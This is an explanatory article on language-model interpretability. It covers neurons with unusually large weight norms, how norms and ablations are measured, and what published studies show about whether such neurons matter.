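# Neurons with unusually large weight norms in language models, and whether they do useful work

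## What is a high-norm neuron, and what would make one useful or degenerate?

A high-norm neuron is a hidden unit of a language model whose weight vectors are much longer than those of the other units in its layer. A model can contain hundreds of thousands of hidden units, and in some models only a handful have weight vectors this long. Length alone does not show whether a neuron matters. The neuron may respond to something in the text, supply a constant that the rest of the model depends on, or be removable without changing the model's predictions.

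Researchers have mostly studied two groups of these neurons. Super neurons, named by Li, Jiang and colleagues (2026) in *The Structural Origin of Attention Sink*, are early-layer neurons that respond to the first token of a text. Entropy neurons are last-layer neurons that adjust the model's confidence in its prediction. Most researchers in this area select neurons by activation or effect rather than by norm, so a result about "important neurons" doesn't necessarily apply to neurons with large weight norms.

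### The residual stream and the feed-forward layer

A transformer language model takes in text as a sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words) and computes, at each position, a probability for every possible next token. It keeps one running vector per token, called the residual stream. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, describe this vector as the sum of the token's original embedding and the outputs of all earlier layers. A layer reads from the stream by multiplying it by a weight matrix and writes to it by adding a vector. Each coordinate of the stream is a residual dimension. OpenAI's GPT-2 small has 768 residual dimensions, and Meta's Llama-2-7B has 4,096.

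Each block of the model has two parts. Attention moves information between tokens, and the feed-forward layer then works on each token separately. In the form that Li and colleagues give for current models, with x the stream at the start of the block:

h = x + Attention(Norm(x))

x′ = h + FFN(Norm(h))

Norm is a normalization layer. LayerNorm subtracts the mean of the coordinates, divides by their standard deviation, and applies a learned scale and shift to each coordinate. RMSNorm, the version in Llama models, divides by the root mean square and applies a learned scale, but does not subtract the mean or apply a shift. With either one, doubling the whole residual stream leaves the next layer's input practically unchanged. A very large write to the stream therefore adds its own direction and also shrinks everything else when the next normalization rescales the total. After the last block,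 the model normalizes once more and multiplies by an unembedding matrix to get a score, or logit, for each token in the vocabulary. Softmax turns the logits into probabilities.

The older, ungated feed-forward layer has two weight matrices, A and B:

FFN(x) = B φ(Ax + b) + c

Here x is the normalized input, b and c are bias vectors, and φ is a simple nonlinear function that passes large positive values and suppresses negative ones. Noam Shazeer proposed gated alternatives in *GLU Variants Improve Transformer* (2020), with three matrices and no biases. The one that Llama models use is SwiGLU:

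FFN(x) = D (SiLU(Gx) ⊙ Ux)

G, U and D are the gate, up and down projections, ⊙ multiplies two vectors entry by entry, and SiLU(z) = z / (1 + e^(−z)). The formula splits into a sum over neurons. Write g for row i of G, u for row i of U and d for column i of D. Then neuron i has the activation

a = SiLU(g · x) × (u · x)

and adds the vector a·d to the residual stream. No other row of G or U enters into a. A neuron is exactly this triple of gate row, up row and down column with a shared index. In an ungated layer it is one row of A and the matching column of B.

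SiLU is close to zero for strongly negative inputs, so the gate row largely determines whether the neuron responds. The up row determines the sign and much of the size of the response. Gerstner and Schütze (2025) point out in *Understanding Gated Neurons in Transformers from Their Input-Output Functionality* that a strong activation can have either sign. The same neuron can therefore add its down column to the residual stream in one context and subtract it in another.

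### Rows, columns and names

Software libraries lay these matrices out differently, so the correct axis for measuring a neuron's norm depends on the library. PyTorch stores the weights of a linear layer with one row per output. The outputs of the gate and up projections are neurons, so each row corresponds to a neuron. The outputs of the down projection are residual dimensions, so each column corresponds to a neuron, and each row holds the weights from every neuron to one residual dimension. A script that takes row norms of all three matrices therefore measures neurons in the first two and residual dimensions in the third.

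Other tools reverse the layout. Hugging Face's *Custom Layers and Utilities* describes the layer class GPT-2 uses as working like a linear layer with transposed weights. The interpretability library TransformerLens multiplies by weights on the right, and its *Transformer Lens Main Demo Notebook* lists GPT-2 small's input matrix as 768 × 3,072 and its output matrix as 3,072 × 768. Li and colleagues write their formulas the same way.

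| Convention | A neuron in the gate, up or input matrix | A neuron in the down or output matrix |
|---|---|---|
| PyTorch linear layer | row | column |
| Hugging Face layer for GPT-2 | column | row |
| TransformerLens | column | row |
| Formulas in Li and colleagues | column | row |

Their main example of a super neuron, in Llama-2-7B, has index 7890, and in their notation its output vector is row 7890 of the down projection. The PyTorch matrix has only 4,096 rows, so requesting that row produces an error. The mistake is harder to notice when the index is below 4,096, because the same request returns a valid vector that describes a residual dimension rather than a neuron.

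The names also vary between papers. Avrahamy, Gur-Arieh and Geva (2026), in *Disentangling MLP Neuron Weights in Vocabulary Space*, define a neuron by the same two rows and one column but call the up projection "in". *Merging Feed-Forward Sublayers for Compressed Transformers* (2025) swaps the labels, calling the branch that passes through the nonlinearity "up" and the other "gate". Whatever a paper calls it, the gate row is the one whose product with the input goes through SiLU.

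### Weight norm, and how far is far

The weight norm of a vector w is its Euclidean length, √(w₁² + w₂² + …). A gated neuron has three of them. What a long gate row does follows from the dot product:

g · x = ‖g‖ ‖x‖ cos θ

where θ is the angle between the row and the input. After RMSNorm with a learned scale of one, an input with 4,096 coordinates has length √4,096 = 64. At a cosine of 0.05, a gate row of length 1 gives 3.2 and a row of length 4 gives 12.8. The long row makes the neuron respond more strongly to the same degree of alignment. A long down column has the corresponding effect on the output side, since each unit of activation then adds a larger vector to the stream.

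A neuron's norm also depends on how the software has prepared the weights. The normalization layer multiplies each coordinate by a learned scale just before the gate and up rows are applied, so software can fold that scale into those rows without changing what the model computes. TransformerLens does this by default, and it also centres the weights that write to the residual stream. Both steps change norms, so two people can load the same model and report different norms for the same neuron.

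A neuron's norm is unusual if it is far from the typical value, relative to the typical spread. Both figures should come from the neuron's own layer, because typical norms can differ between layers. Take a toy layer of nine neurons with gate-row norms 0.92, 0.95, 0.97, 0.99, 1.00, 1.02, 1.04, 1.08 and 3.10. The median is 1.00. The distances from the median are 0, 0.01, 0.02, 0.03, 0.04, 0.05, 0.08, 0.08 and 2.10, and their median is 0.04. Multiplying this by 1.4826, which makes it comparable to a standard deviation for bell-shaped data, gives a robust spread of about 0.059. The last neuron is about 35 spreads above the median, and every other neuron is within 1.4 spreads of it.

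The ordinary mean and standard deviation do worse here. The outlier raises the mean to 1.23 and the standard deviation to about 0.66, so it is only 2.8 standard deviations above the mean and falls below the usual cutoff of three. In a layer of thousands of neurons, a single outlier distorts these figures far less, though a group of outliers can still distort them.

The threshold is a convention. Each Llama-2-7B layer has 11,008 neurons, so even if their norms followed a perfect bell curve, about 15 would lie above a cut at three spreads by chance. None would lie above a cut at six, which falls at about 1.36 in the toy layer. Li and colleagues identified super neurons from plots of gate and up norms in which a few neurons stand well clear of the rest. This works for extreme cases but doesn't settle borderline ones.

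### Perplexity and the two ablations

Perplexity measures how well a model predicts a text. It is the exponential of the average negative log-probability that the model gives to the correct next token:

perplexity = exp( −(1/T) Σ log p(correct token) )

with T the number of predicted tokens. A model that gives every correct token a probability of 1/20 has a perplexity of 20, and lower is better. Many tools report the quantity inside the exponential, the loss, and small differences there become large ones in perplexity. In the TransformerLens notebook, disabling one attention head in GPT-2 small's first layer raises the loss on a single sentence from 3.999 to 5.453. In perplexity that is a rise from about 55 to about 233. The comparison is sound only for the same text and the same division into tokens.

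To find out what a neuron contributes, researchers replace its activation with a fixed value and measure the perplexity again. Zero ablation uses zero, which removes both the neuron's average activation and its variation around that average. Mean ablation uses the neuron's average activation over a sample of text, so it removes only the variation.

Suppose a neuron has an activation of 50 on every token. Mean ablation changes nothing, because it replaces 50 with 50. Zero ablation removes 50 times the neuron's down column from every token's residual stream, which might be harmless or wreck the model. Now suppose a neuron has an activation of 10 on one token in a hundred and zero on the rest. Its mean is 0.1, so the two ablations do nearly the same thing.

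The effect of mean ablation on a first-token neuron depends on which positions are averaged. If a neuron's activation is 500 on the first token of each 1,000-token text and zero elsewhere, its mean over all positions is 0.5. Replacing the first-token activation with that mean removes almost the entire signal, much as zero ablation would. The mean over first tokens only is 500, so using that mean instead leaves the signal in place.

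Setting a neuron to zero may also give it a value that it never takes when the model runs normally, and *Circuit Breaking* (2023) observes that such a value can itself act as a strong signal to later parts of the model. Li and Janson (2024), in *Optimal ablation for interpretability*, separate two sources of damage. Deletion is the loss of information about the input that the component carried. Spoofing is the harm from the replacement value, which may make the model treat the text as a different text or put the model in a state that never arose in training.

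To isolate the effect of deleting a component's information, one can replace its output with the constant that does the least harm. When GPT-2 small had to complete a sentence with the right name, this replacement did 11.1% as much damage as zero ablation for the median component, and 33.0% as much as mean ablation. The components tested were attention heads and whole feed-forward layers, so the proportions may not hold for single neurons. Still, a large rise in perplexity under zero ablation is weak evidence that a component carried much information.

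A neuron that always gives the same value carries no information about the input. The best constant to replace it with is that value, so Li and Janson's measure would score it at zero even if deleting the neuron ruined every prediction. Testing a neuron that might be supplying a constant therefore requires both zero ablation, which tests whether the model still works when the neuron is deleted and nothing else is adjusted, and mean ablation, which tests whether the neuron's variation matters.

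### Four senses of near-degenerate

A near-degenerate neuron contributes almost nothing of its own. This can happen in four ways, and a test for one will often miss the others.

The neuron may be inactive or constant, with an activation that stays near zero or near some other fixed value whatever the text. *Aurora* (Dewulf, Pai and colleagues, 2026), a paper on a training algorithm, classes a neuron in a released model as dead if it meets two criteria. Its gate and up rows must both have less than 1% of the layer's average leverage, a measure of how strongly a row takes part in the training updates, and its root-mean-square activation must be below 5% of the layer's median. The paper applies this test to prose, code and mathematics, which is sensible because a neuron that is inactive on prose may respond to code. The test doesn't detect constant neurons with large activations, because a neuron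 fixed at 50 also has a large root-mean-square activation. Detecting those requires measuring how much the activation varies.

Duplication is harder to see from activations. Within one neuron, the up row may be a multiple of the gate row, u = c·g. With z = g · x, the activation becomes c·z·SiLU(z), which depends on a single projection of the input, so the up row adds no second condition. Two neurons with identical gate and up rows have identical activations, so a single neuron with the sum of their down columns could replace them exactly. Such duplicates can also make ablation misleading, because each may look dispensable when it is removed and the other remains. The natural test for duplication is the cosine between weight vectors. Gerstner and Schütze count a cosine as clearly different from zero when its absolute value exceeds 0.5, which suits their sorting of neurons into broad types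 but is far too loose to establish a duplicate.

A neuron can also be active and distinctive but write in a direction that later layers do not read. For example, LayerNorm subtracts the mean of the coordinates before every read, so a neuron that adds the same number to all residual dimensions has no effect downstream, however large the norm of its down column. It would have an effect under RMSNorm, which does not subtract the mean. More often, the later weight matrices have small but nonzero components along the neuron's output direction. Even then, the neuron may have an indirect effect, because its output can increase the norm of the residual stream and so shrink everything else at the next normalization. Entropy neurons are the standard example.

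Finally, a small norm in one of a neuron's weight vectors may cancel a large norm in another. An up row of length 20 with a down column of length 0.05 gives the same output as the same two directions at length 1 each, because the output depends on the two lengths only through their product. One extreme norm alone may therefore be unrelated to what the neuron does.

### Three senses of useful

The most familiar kind of useful neuron detects something in the text, such as a word, a topic, a grammatical pattern or a piece of code. Its activation varies with the content, and the model's predictions get worse when mean ablation removes that variation. A credible case that a neuron is useful in this way also needs an explanation of what it responds to, tested on text that wasn't used to form the explanation.

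A neuron may instead supply a fixed signal that the model needs. The signal might be the same on every token, or on the first token of every sequence, regardless of what the text is about. Such a neuron is degenerate as a detector but may still be indispensable. Zero ablation harms the model's performance, while mean ablation over the matching positions has little effect.

The remaining possibility is that the neuron regulates other computations. It changes how strongly other signals affect the output, for instance through the scale of a normalization layer or the attention a token receives, without directly favouring any particular next token. Showing this requires holding the intermediate step fixed, for example by freezing the normalization scale at its original value, and checking whether the neuron's effect disappears.

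A neuron can affect a model's outputs without being useful. *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model*, an article on the Transformer Circuits site, distinguishes three quantities for the connections in a small model: the size of a weight, its effectiveness (how far it moves the model's outputs) and its helpfulness (whether removing it raises the loss).

In the terms of *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model*, a high-norm neuron can be ineffective, or it can be effective but harmful. A high-norm neuron whose removal lowers perplexity would be neither near-degenerate nor useful, because it affects the model's predictions but makes them worse.

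## What can a neuron's weights alone tell us about its importance?

A neuron's three weight vectors fix what it computes, but the length of any one of them can mislead. In a gated layer, the neuron adds this vector to the residual stream:

SiLU(g · x) × (u · x) × d

Multiplying a neuron's up row u by a nonzero number c and dividing its down column d by c leaves its output unchanged for every input, because the two changes cancel. Because of this rescaling symmetry, a long up row or a long down column is not in itself evidence that the neuron does anything unusual. The product ‖u‖‖d‖ is more informative than either norm alone, since rescaling doesn't change it.

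Take an up row of length 8 and a down column of length 0.5. With c = 1/4, the lengths become 2 and 2. The two versions compute the same function, and both have a product of 4, yet a ranking by up norm puts the original far ahead and a ranking by down norm puts it far behind. They also differ in the sum of their squared lengths, which is 64 + 0.25 = 64.25 for the original and 4 + 4 = 8 for the rescaled version. For lengths s and t,

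s² + t² = (s − t)² + 2st

so for a fixed product the sum is smallest when the two lengths are equal. Training often penalizes exactly this sum.

### Why the gate row is different

Multiplying the gate row by c does not multiply the SiLU output by c, because SiLU is nonlinear. SiLU(1) is 0.731 and SiLU(2) is 1.762, so doubling the gate row more than doubles the response to an input of 1. SiLU(−1) is −0.269 and SiLU(−2) is −0.238, so the same doubling weakens the response to an input of −1. No change to the up row or the down column can undo both effects at once.

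The gate norm is therefore meaningful on its own, because it sets how sharply the neuron switches on. Suppose a gate row has a dot product of 1 with one input and −1 with another. If the row is made ten times shorter, SiLU gives 0.0525 and −0.0475, so the gate is close to linear. If it is made ten times longer instead, SiLU gives almost exactly 10 and −0.0005, so the gate is nearly an on/off switch.

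In ungated layers, the effect of rescaling a neuron's weights depends on the activation function. ReLU passes positive values unchanged and sets negative ones to zero, so multiplying its input by a positive factor multiplies its output by the same factor. One can therefore scale up a ReLU neuron's input row and bias and scale down its output column by the same factor without changing the layer's output. GPT-2 uses GELU, a smooth function shaped much like SiLU, so the same rescaling only approximately preserves the output.

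### Normalization gains

Folding the normalization layer's learned scales, or gains, into the rows that read from the stream can change which neurons look long. Gurnee, Horsley and colleagues (2024), in *Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models*, fold them in before analysing any weights:

W_eff = W diag(γ)

where γ holds one gain per residual dimension. Suppose the gains on two dimensions are 0.1 and 1, and two neurons have the rows (5, 0) and (0, 1). The stored lengths are 5 and 1, but the effective lengths are 5 × 0.1 = 0.5 and 1 × 1 = 1, and the order reverses. A neuron can look like an extreme outlier only because it reads from a dimension with a tiny gain.

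Folding is right for studying what a neuron does, but the penalty on its weights during training depends on the stored values, because the optimizer shrinks those.

### The weight-decay argument

Most language models are trained with weight decay, which shrinks every weight by a small proportion at each step. In plain gradient descent, this is the same as adding a penalty of (λ/2)‖w‖² to the loss, where λ sets the strength of the decay. Gurnee and colleagues hypothesized that neurons with large norms would be more interesting or important because they incur a larger penalty. *Confidence Regulation Neurons in Language Models* (2024) applies the same reasoning to entropy neurons.

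The argument is exact if training has settled, meaning that no small change to the weights would reduce the loss plus the penalty. Shrinking the up row by 1% then lowers the penalty by 0.01 × λ‖u‖², so it must raise the loss by the same amount, or training would already have shortened the row. Shrinking an up row of length 8 by 1% therefore raises the loss 16 times as much as shrinking one of length 2 by 1%.

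The same reasoning implies that the up and down norms should match. Shrinking u by 1% and shrinking d by 1% have the same effect on the neuron's output, so they raise the loss equally. They must then also reduce the penalty equally, which requires ‖u‖ = ‖d‖. The neuron with norms 8 and 0.5 should drift toward 2 and 2.

How fast the imbalance shrinks depends on the training run. In gradient descent with very small steps, the difference ‖u‖² − ‖d‖² shrinks by a factor of e^(−2ληn) after n steps at learning rate η. With λ = 0.1 and η = 0.0003, 55% of the imbalance remains after 10,000 steps and 0.25% after 100,000. In practice, the learning rate usually falls during training, which slows this process. The common optimizer AdamW also divides each weight's gradient by a running estimate of that gradient's size, so the up row and the down column no longer receive matching updates. Training therefore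 only tends toward balance, and it is safer to check both norms than to assume they match.

Neurons that rarely fire are a bigger problem for the argument. The loss can adjust a neuron's weights only on tokens where the neuron fires, so if it never fires, only weight decay changes them. At the settings above, decay would shrink the weights to 74% of their length after 10,000 steps and to 5% after 100,000. A neuron that stopped firing early in training should therefore end up with short weights, but one that stopped near the end, when the learning rate was low, could keep long weights that do nothing.

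Inactive neurons are common in some models. Voita, Ferrando and Nalmpantis (2023), in *Neurons in Large Language Models*, ran more than 20 million tokens of varied text and code through Meta's OPT models, which have ungated ReLU layers. They counted a neuron as dead if its activation was zero on every token. In the largest model, with 66 billion parameters, more than 70% of the neurons in some layers were dead. All the layers with many dead neurons were in the first half of the network. As Voita and colleagues point out, some of these neurons may respond to patterns too rare to appear in the sample. A neuron that fires once in 100 million tokens would probably look dead in their test, but it would fire about a thousand times in a training run of 100 billion tokens. They did not compare weight norms, so their result doesn't show whether any of the dead neurons had unusually large weight norms.

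Gurnee and colleagues looked at neurons chosen by norm in a replication of GPT-2 medium. Most of the largest were "relatively uninteresting", and most of those fired on the token that marks the beginning of a sequence. The fifteenth largest was an entropy neuron, whose direct effect on the logits varied less than that of any other neuron in the model. The weight-decay argument therefore led to something new, but only after a list of neurons that detect nothing in the text. However, "uninteresting" describes only the features these neurons detect. A first-token neuron could still supply a fixed signal that the model needs, which would also justify a large norm despite the weight-decay penalty.

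In a separate test in the same paper, the researchers compared neurons' activations across five existing copies of the model, which another group had trained from different random starting points. They looked for neurons that fired on the same inputs in every copy, and called a neuron universal if its correlation across copies exceeded a baseline by more than 0.5. Of the model's 98,304 neurons, 1,253 qualified. These universal neurons, which are often interpretable, typically had large norms for their layer, measured as the sum of the squared input and output norms. This doesn't show that the neurons with the largest norms tend to be interpretable, and the list of first-token neurons suggests they don't.

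Gurnee and colleagues were also surprised to find 105 first-token neurons, when one neuron with a larger output norm could seemingly do the work of several. One of their suggested explanations is that decay rewards spreading a computation out. Whether it does so depends on the type of layer. In a GELU layer, suppose that k copies share an input row of length r and together write a vector of length T. Their total squared norm is

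k r² + T²/k

so two copies are cheaper than one when T is more than about 1.4 times r. In a gated layer each copy needs its own gate row, while the up and down norms can rebalance. With P as the product of up and down norms that a single neuron would need, k copies cost

k‖g‖² + 2P

and one neuron is always cheapest. The incentive to duplicate exists in GPT-2, then, but not in a Llama-style layer. Even in GPT-2 it may not explain much. Few of the apparent duplicates had nearly identical weights, which led Gurnee and colleagues to favour other explanations, such as neurons that share a common trigger but differ on rarer ones.

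### Does weight size predict importance?

Deleting a neuron changes its layer's output by a·d, where a is the activation. Liu, Song and colleagues (2024), in *FFSplit*, a paper on compressing language models, write the squared error over a set of tokens as

(sum of a² over tokens) × ‖d‖²

This expression depends on the neuron's activation as well as its down norm, so a neuron with a short down column and huge activations can change the layer's output much more than one with a long column and tiny activations.

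Liu and colleagues tested the other half of the product by ranking the neurons of BERT-Base, an older ungated model, by activation size. They call this "output norm", although it is not a weight norm. Removing the top 3% of neurons in every layer lowered accuracy far more than removing the bottom 3%. They then ranked neurons by the full product, kept the top quarter intact, and compressed the rest. After some further training, the average score on a set of language tasks fell from 81.4 to 81.1. It fell to 79.8 when they compressed all neurons equally to reach the same total size. Activation size clearly matters here, but the experiment doesn't show whether weight norm adds anything.

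Cherilyn and Safaai (2026), in *Supernodes and Halos*, compared weight norms with importance directly, in Llama-3.1-8B. They estimated how much the loss would rise on deleting each neuron, using

½ × average of (a × (d · ∇))²

where ∇ is the gradient of the loss with respect to the layer's output. They then ranked the 14,336 neurons of each layer by this estimate and by several simpler measures. The median rank correlations across layers were:

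| Measure | Rank correlation with estimated loss increase |
|---|---|
| Down norm | −0.003 |
| Up norm | −0.005 |
| Gate norm | 0.154 |
| Mean squared activation | 0.321 |

The symmetry explains part of this pattern. Rescaling changes the up and down norms but not the loss estimate, so either norm could predict importance poorly even if their product predicted it well. But if weight decay had roughly balanced the two norms, each would track the product, and both correlations would reflect how well the product predicts importance. So either the norms are far from balanced or the product also predicts little. Of the three norms, only the gate norm, which rescaling cannot change, has a visible relationship to importance, and it is weak. These figures describe most of the layer's neurons. A handful of extreme neurons among the 14,336 could all be essential without noticeably changing a rank correlation.

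Cherilyn and Safaai also deleted half of the feed-forward neurons without retraining. Deleting the neurons with the smallest weights, summed over all three vectors, raised perplexity from 6.2 to about 9,800. Deleting neurons at random raised it to about 17,400, and deleting those with the smallest activations raised it only to 65.5. Of the 1% of neurons whose deletion was estimated to increase loss the most, the weight-based rule removed 41.7%, not much better than the 50% or so expected by chance.

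In Google's Gemma 2 model with 2 billion parameters, a weight-based rule for removing neurons did worse than chance. In *The Role of Outgoing Connection Heterogeneity in Feedforward Layers*, Stahlberg and Kumar (2025) removed a quarter of the feed-forward neurons without using any data to choose them. One rule removed the neurons with the smallest down norms, and another removed those with the most even down columns. To measure evenness, they divided each entry's absolute value by the sum of the absolute values in the column, giving shares r₁, r₂, …, and computed the entropy, −Σ r log r. The columns (4, 0, 0, 0) and (2, 2, 2, 2) both have length 4, but the first has an entropy of 0 and the second has an entropy of log 4 ≈ 1.39, the maximum for four entries.

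| Neurons removed | Average over seven benchmarks | TriviaQA (factual questions) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 59.17 | 60.24 |
| Most even down columns | 44.96 | 23.51 |
| Random | 38.81 | 8.41 |
| Smallest down norms | 23.40 | 0.00 |

The model evidently needed some of the neurons with short down columns. This is unsurprising given the rescaling symmetry, because a neuron with a short down column can have a long up row. Entropy avoids that problem because multiplying a column by a constant doesn't change the shares used to calculate it. Stahlberg and Kumar also fine-tuned the model with an extra loss term that rewards uneven down columns, and its score on grade-school mathematics was 2.71% higher than with ordinary fine-tuning. Applying the same term to the rows that read from the stream improved the score by less than 1%.

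Both deletion experiments removed the neurons with the smallest weight norms. They show that a neuron with a small norm can still be important, but leave open whether a very large norm makes a neuron essential.

Some evidence about the largest weights comes from image classifiers, though it concerns single weights rather than whole neurons. In *Are the High-Weight Neurons the Important Ones in Image Classification Neural Networks?*, Chen, Yin and colleagues (2026) found that only about 25% of the largest 10% of weights were also among the 10% that mattered most for accuracy, compared with 10% expected by chance. When they deleted groups of large weights and retrained the rest, the lasting damage in the two deeper networks came mostly from deleting weights near the top 0.1% by size. They caution that the overlap figures are less reliable for large networks, where deleting one weight changes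 accuracy by little more than noise. In language models, Apple describes super weights, single parameters that disproportionately affect the whole model, but a neuron containing one need not have an unusual norm.

### Testing for a feature without running the model

If length says little about what a neuron does, the direction of its weights may say more. One test multiplies the down column by the unembedding matrix, which gives a score for every token in the vocabulary, and asks how concentrated those scores are. The measure is kurtosis:

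kurtosis = average of (z − μ)⁴ / σ⁴

where z is a token's score, and μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation over the vocabulary. A bell curve has a kurtosis of 3. If a neuron raises 10 tokens out of 10,000 equally and leaves the rest alone, its kurtosis is about 998. Multiplying the down column by a constant changes nothing, so the test is independent of norm.

In 2024, Gurnee and colleagues used kurtosis to find neurons that promote or suppress a coherent set of tokens, such as years. Avrahamy and colleagues later tested the measure on neurons that other researchers had already tied to single concepts. The median concept neuron had a higher kurtosis than 90% of random neurons from the same layers in Llama-2-7B, and 95% in OLMo-7B. Kurtosis therefore helps distinguish concept neurons from random ones, but only loosely, since about 1,100 of the 11,008 neurons in a Llama-2-7B layer would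 score above the median concept neuron.

Low kurtosis is even weaker evidence. A neuron that raises the scores of half the vocabulary and lowers the other half by the same amount has a kurtosis of 1, the lowest possible. Gurnee and colleagues found neurons roughly like this, including one that separates tokens beginning with a space from the rest. A neuron may also mix several concepts. Avrahamy and colleagues split neurons' weight vectors into directions with higher kurtosis, then had the model decode down columns into text. Removing one direction from a column cut the tokens associated with that direction by 87–90% in the decoded text. High kurtosis can also mislead, because a few poorly trained tokens have such extreme embeddings that they dominate the scores.

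The projection also assumes that the neuron writes in roughly the same coordinates as the vocabulary, which is more plausible in late layers than early ones. Avrahamy and colleagues chose layers with this in mind and sampled 100 neurons at random from each for their main experiments. They did not select neurons for high norms.

The other test compares neurons with the parts of a transcoder, a separate network that researchers train to predict a feed-forward layer's output from its input. A transcoder usually has many more hidden units than the layer it imitates, and only a few of these units, called features, are active on any token. Each feature has an encoder, the direction it reads, and a decoder, the direction it writes. Researchers often analyse features instead of neurons because a feature is more likely to respond to one recognizable thing.

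In *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders*, Shabalin and Piotrowski (2026) found that many features are close copies of single neurons. They call a feature a neuron feature if its encoder and decoder both have a cosine similarity above 0.6 or 0.7 with those of the same neuron. Across 13 public transcoders for Gemma, Qwen and Llama models, neuron features accounted for a large share of feature activity in late layers. In the late layers of the 1-billion-parameter Gemma 3 model, they made up 5.9% of features but 57.9% of feature activations. In those of the 27-billion-parameter model, they made up 37.1% of features and 82.8% of activations.

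Most of the matches also reappear when the transcoder is retrained from a different random start. In one comparison of transcoders with about 32,000 features, 7,600 of the 8,100 features that matched a neuron reappeared, compared with only about 2,200 of the other 24,000. A match is therefore decent evidence that a neuron's direction is a stable unit of the layer's computation. But matches don't single out a small group of neurons. In one layer of Gemma 3 4B, 93% of all neurons had a match in a transcoder with 256,000 features.

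The test can also mislead for high-norm neurons because it combines a gated neuron's two reading rows, the gate row g and the up row u, without adjusting for their lengths. Shabalin and Piotrowski use u + g as the encoder when u · x is positive and u − g when it is negative. This works well when the rows have similar lengths. If they are perpendicular and the up row is eight times longer, u + g lies only 7° from the up row, although the input direction that maximizes the product (g · x)(u · x) is halfway between the two, at 45°. A transcoder feature pointing exactly in that halfway direction would have a cosine of only 0.79 with u + g. Dividing each row by its length before combining them would remove the distortion.

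Shabalin and Piotrowski report their matches for neurons in general and do not break them down by norm. In the early layers of Gemma 3 4B, neuron features account for almost none of the activity, so the lack of a match there is no reason to doubt that a neuron does useful work any more than its neighbours do, whatever its norm.

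## Where are high-norm neurons found, and how does training produce them?

High-norm neurons usually don't show up in a histogram of a language model's weights. In *Basic Facts about Language Model Internals* (2023), the AI safety company Conjecture surveyed the GPT-2 family and found that the entries of the weight matrices have a nearly Gaussian distribution without outliers. Only the gains and biases of the normalization layers had clear outliers.

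A matrix can look like this and still contain a few very long rows, because a histogram pools all the entries without recording which row each came from. The input matrix of a GPT-2 medium feed-forward layer has 4,096 neurons with 1,024 weights each. If every weight were drawn independently from a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1, the row norms would cluster around 32, with a standard deviation of about 0.7. Stretching one row by 20% would raise its norm to 38.4, nine standard deviations above the average, but the histogram of 4.2 million entries would look the same. Even stretching a row fivefold, to a norm of 160, would add only a faint tail containing at most 0.02% of the entries. Row norms vary more in a trained model, so a 20% stretch would stand out less among them, but it would be just as hard to see in the histogram.

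Conjecture also found evidence that the matrices are less random than they look in histograms. Singular values measure how strongly a matrix stretches inputs along its main directions. The toy matrix's singular values would all lie between about 32 and 96, but those of the real GPT-2 matrices follow a power law. A row of length 160 would raise the largest singular value to at least 160, so long rows would distort the toy matrix's pattern, as would many other kinds of structure.

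The norm of a whole weight matrix reveals little about single neurons. Replacing one of 4,096 equal rows with a row five times as long raises the matrix's norm by only 0.3%. But matrix norms can vary with depth, so a neuron's norm needs to be compared with others in its layer. In GPT-2 small and medium, Conjecture found that the norms of matrices that write to the residual stream grow with depth, while the norms of those that read from it stay level or start large and quickly shrink. However, *Low-rank bias, weight decay, and model merging in neural networks* (2025) reports that each type of matrix keeps roughly the same norm across the layers of Phi-2 and GPT-J.

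For newer models, *Analysis on distribution and clustering of weight* (2025) reports Gaussian-looking weights in Llama 3.2-1B, SmolLM2 and Qwen2, based on plots of 2,000 random values per matrix. Llama 3.2-1B has about 131,000 gate rows across its 16 layers, so these samples would most likely miss any particular row.

### Which models and layers have large weights?

Looking for extreme entries within each column is more informative. In *Systematic Outliers in Large Language Models*, An, Zhao and colleagues (2025) divided the largest value in each column by the column's mean. In Llama-2-7B, this ratio was unusually high in the down projections of layer 2 and the last two layers, 31 and 32 (counting from 1). In every case they checked, the outlying weights belonged to the same neurons as the extreme activations.

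A neuron can score high on this ratio without having a high weight norm. If a down column has 4,096 entries of size 1, its norm is 64. Raising one entry to 30 gives a ratio of about 30 but a norm of only 71. Raising it to 300 gives a norm of 307, almost five times the original. A single entry therefore has to be enormous to give its neuron a high norm. A neuron can also have a high norm and a low ratio, if all its entries are somewhat large.

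*VISIT* (2023), a paper on visualizing information flow in GPT models, found that in each of the last six layers of GPT-2 medium, at least one neuron was among the 100 most active of the layer's 4,096 neurons more than 85% of the time. These neurons had exceptionally high norms in the output matrix, and three very large entries stood out in the layer shown in detail. GPT-2 medium therefore has high-norm neurons even though its weights look Gaussian in Conjecture's histograms. However, the search was for constantly active neurons, so it would have missed high-norm neurons that rarely fire.

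Li and colleagues identified super neurons such as number 7890 from plots of neuron norms in the second layer of Llama-2-7B. These plots remain the most direct measurement of norms in a modern gated model.

*House of Cards* (2024) covers many more models but selects neurons by activation. For each of 18 models it lists one layer and the five neurons with the most extreme activations there. The first neuron on each list was:

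| Model | Layer, counting from 1 | Neuron |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 2 | 7890 |
| Llama-2-13B | 4 | 7678 |
| Llama-3-8B | 2 | 2427 |
| Llama-3-70B | 4 | 16581 |
| Llama-3.1-405B | 6 | 11891 |
| Mistral-7B | 2 | 7310 |
| Mixtral-8x7B | 2 (expert 4) | 7310 |
| Phi-3-mini | 3 | 808 |
| Phi-3-medium | 6 | 181 |
| Gemma 2 2B | 2 | 1257 |

All these neurons are in the first six layers, even in a model as large as Llama-3.1-405B. The list includes both a base and an instruction-tuned version of eight models, and the two versions of each model have the same layer and first neuron. Pretraining therefore produces these neurons, and later tuning leaves them in place. In Llama-2-7B, searching by activation and searching by norm find the same neuron. The other neurons in the table may also have unusually long rows, but their large activations don't prove it, since a neuron with ordinary rows can respond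 strongly to an input that aligns well with them.

No one appears to have published a census of neurons by weight norm across current models, though it would take little compute because it needs only the weights. Researchers have found some high-norm neurons in early layers and some near the end of the network, but the evidence doesn't establish how many a typical model has, how long their weight vectors are relative to others in the same layer, or whether the middle layers have any.

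### How the gate and up rows come to align

A gated neuron multiplies two projections of its input. If the gate row and the up row both give 10, the activation is SiLU(10) × 10, or about 100, but if the up row gives only 1, the activation is about 10. For rows of a given length, the product is largest when both rows point along the input. A neuron whose gate and up rows are parallel can therefore reach more extreme activations than one whose rows point in different directions.

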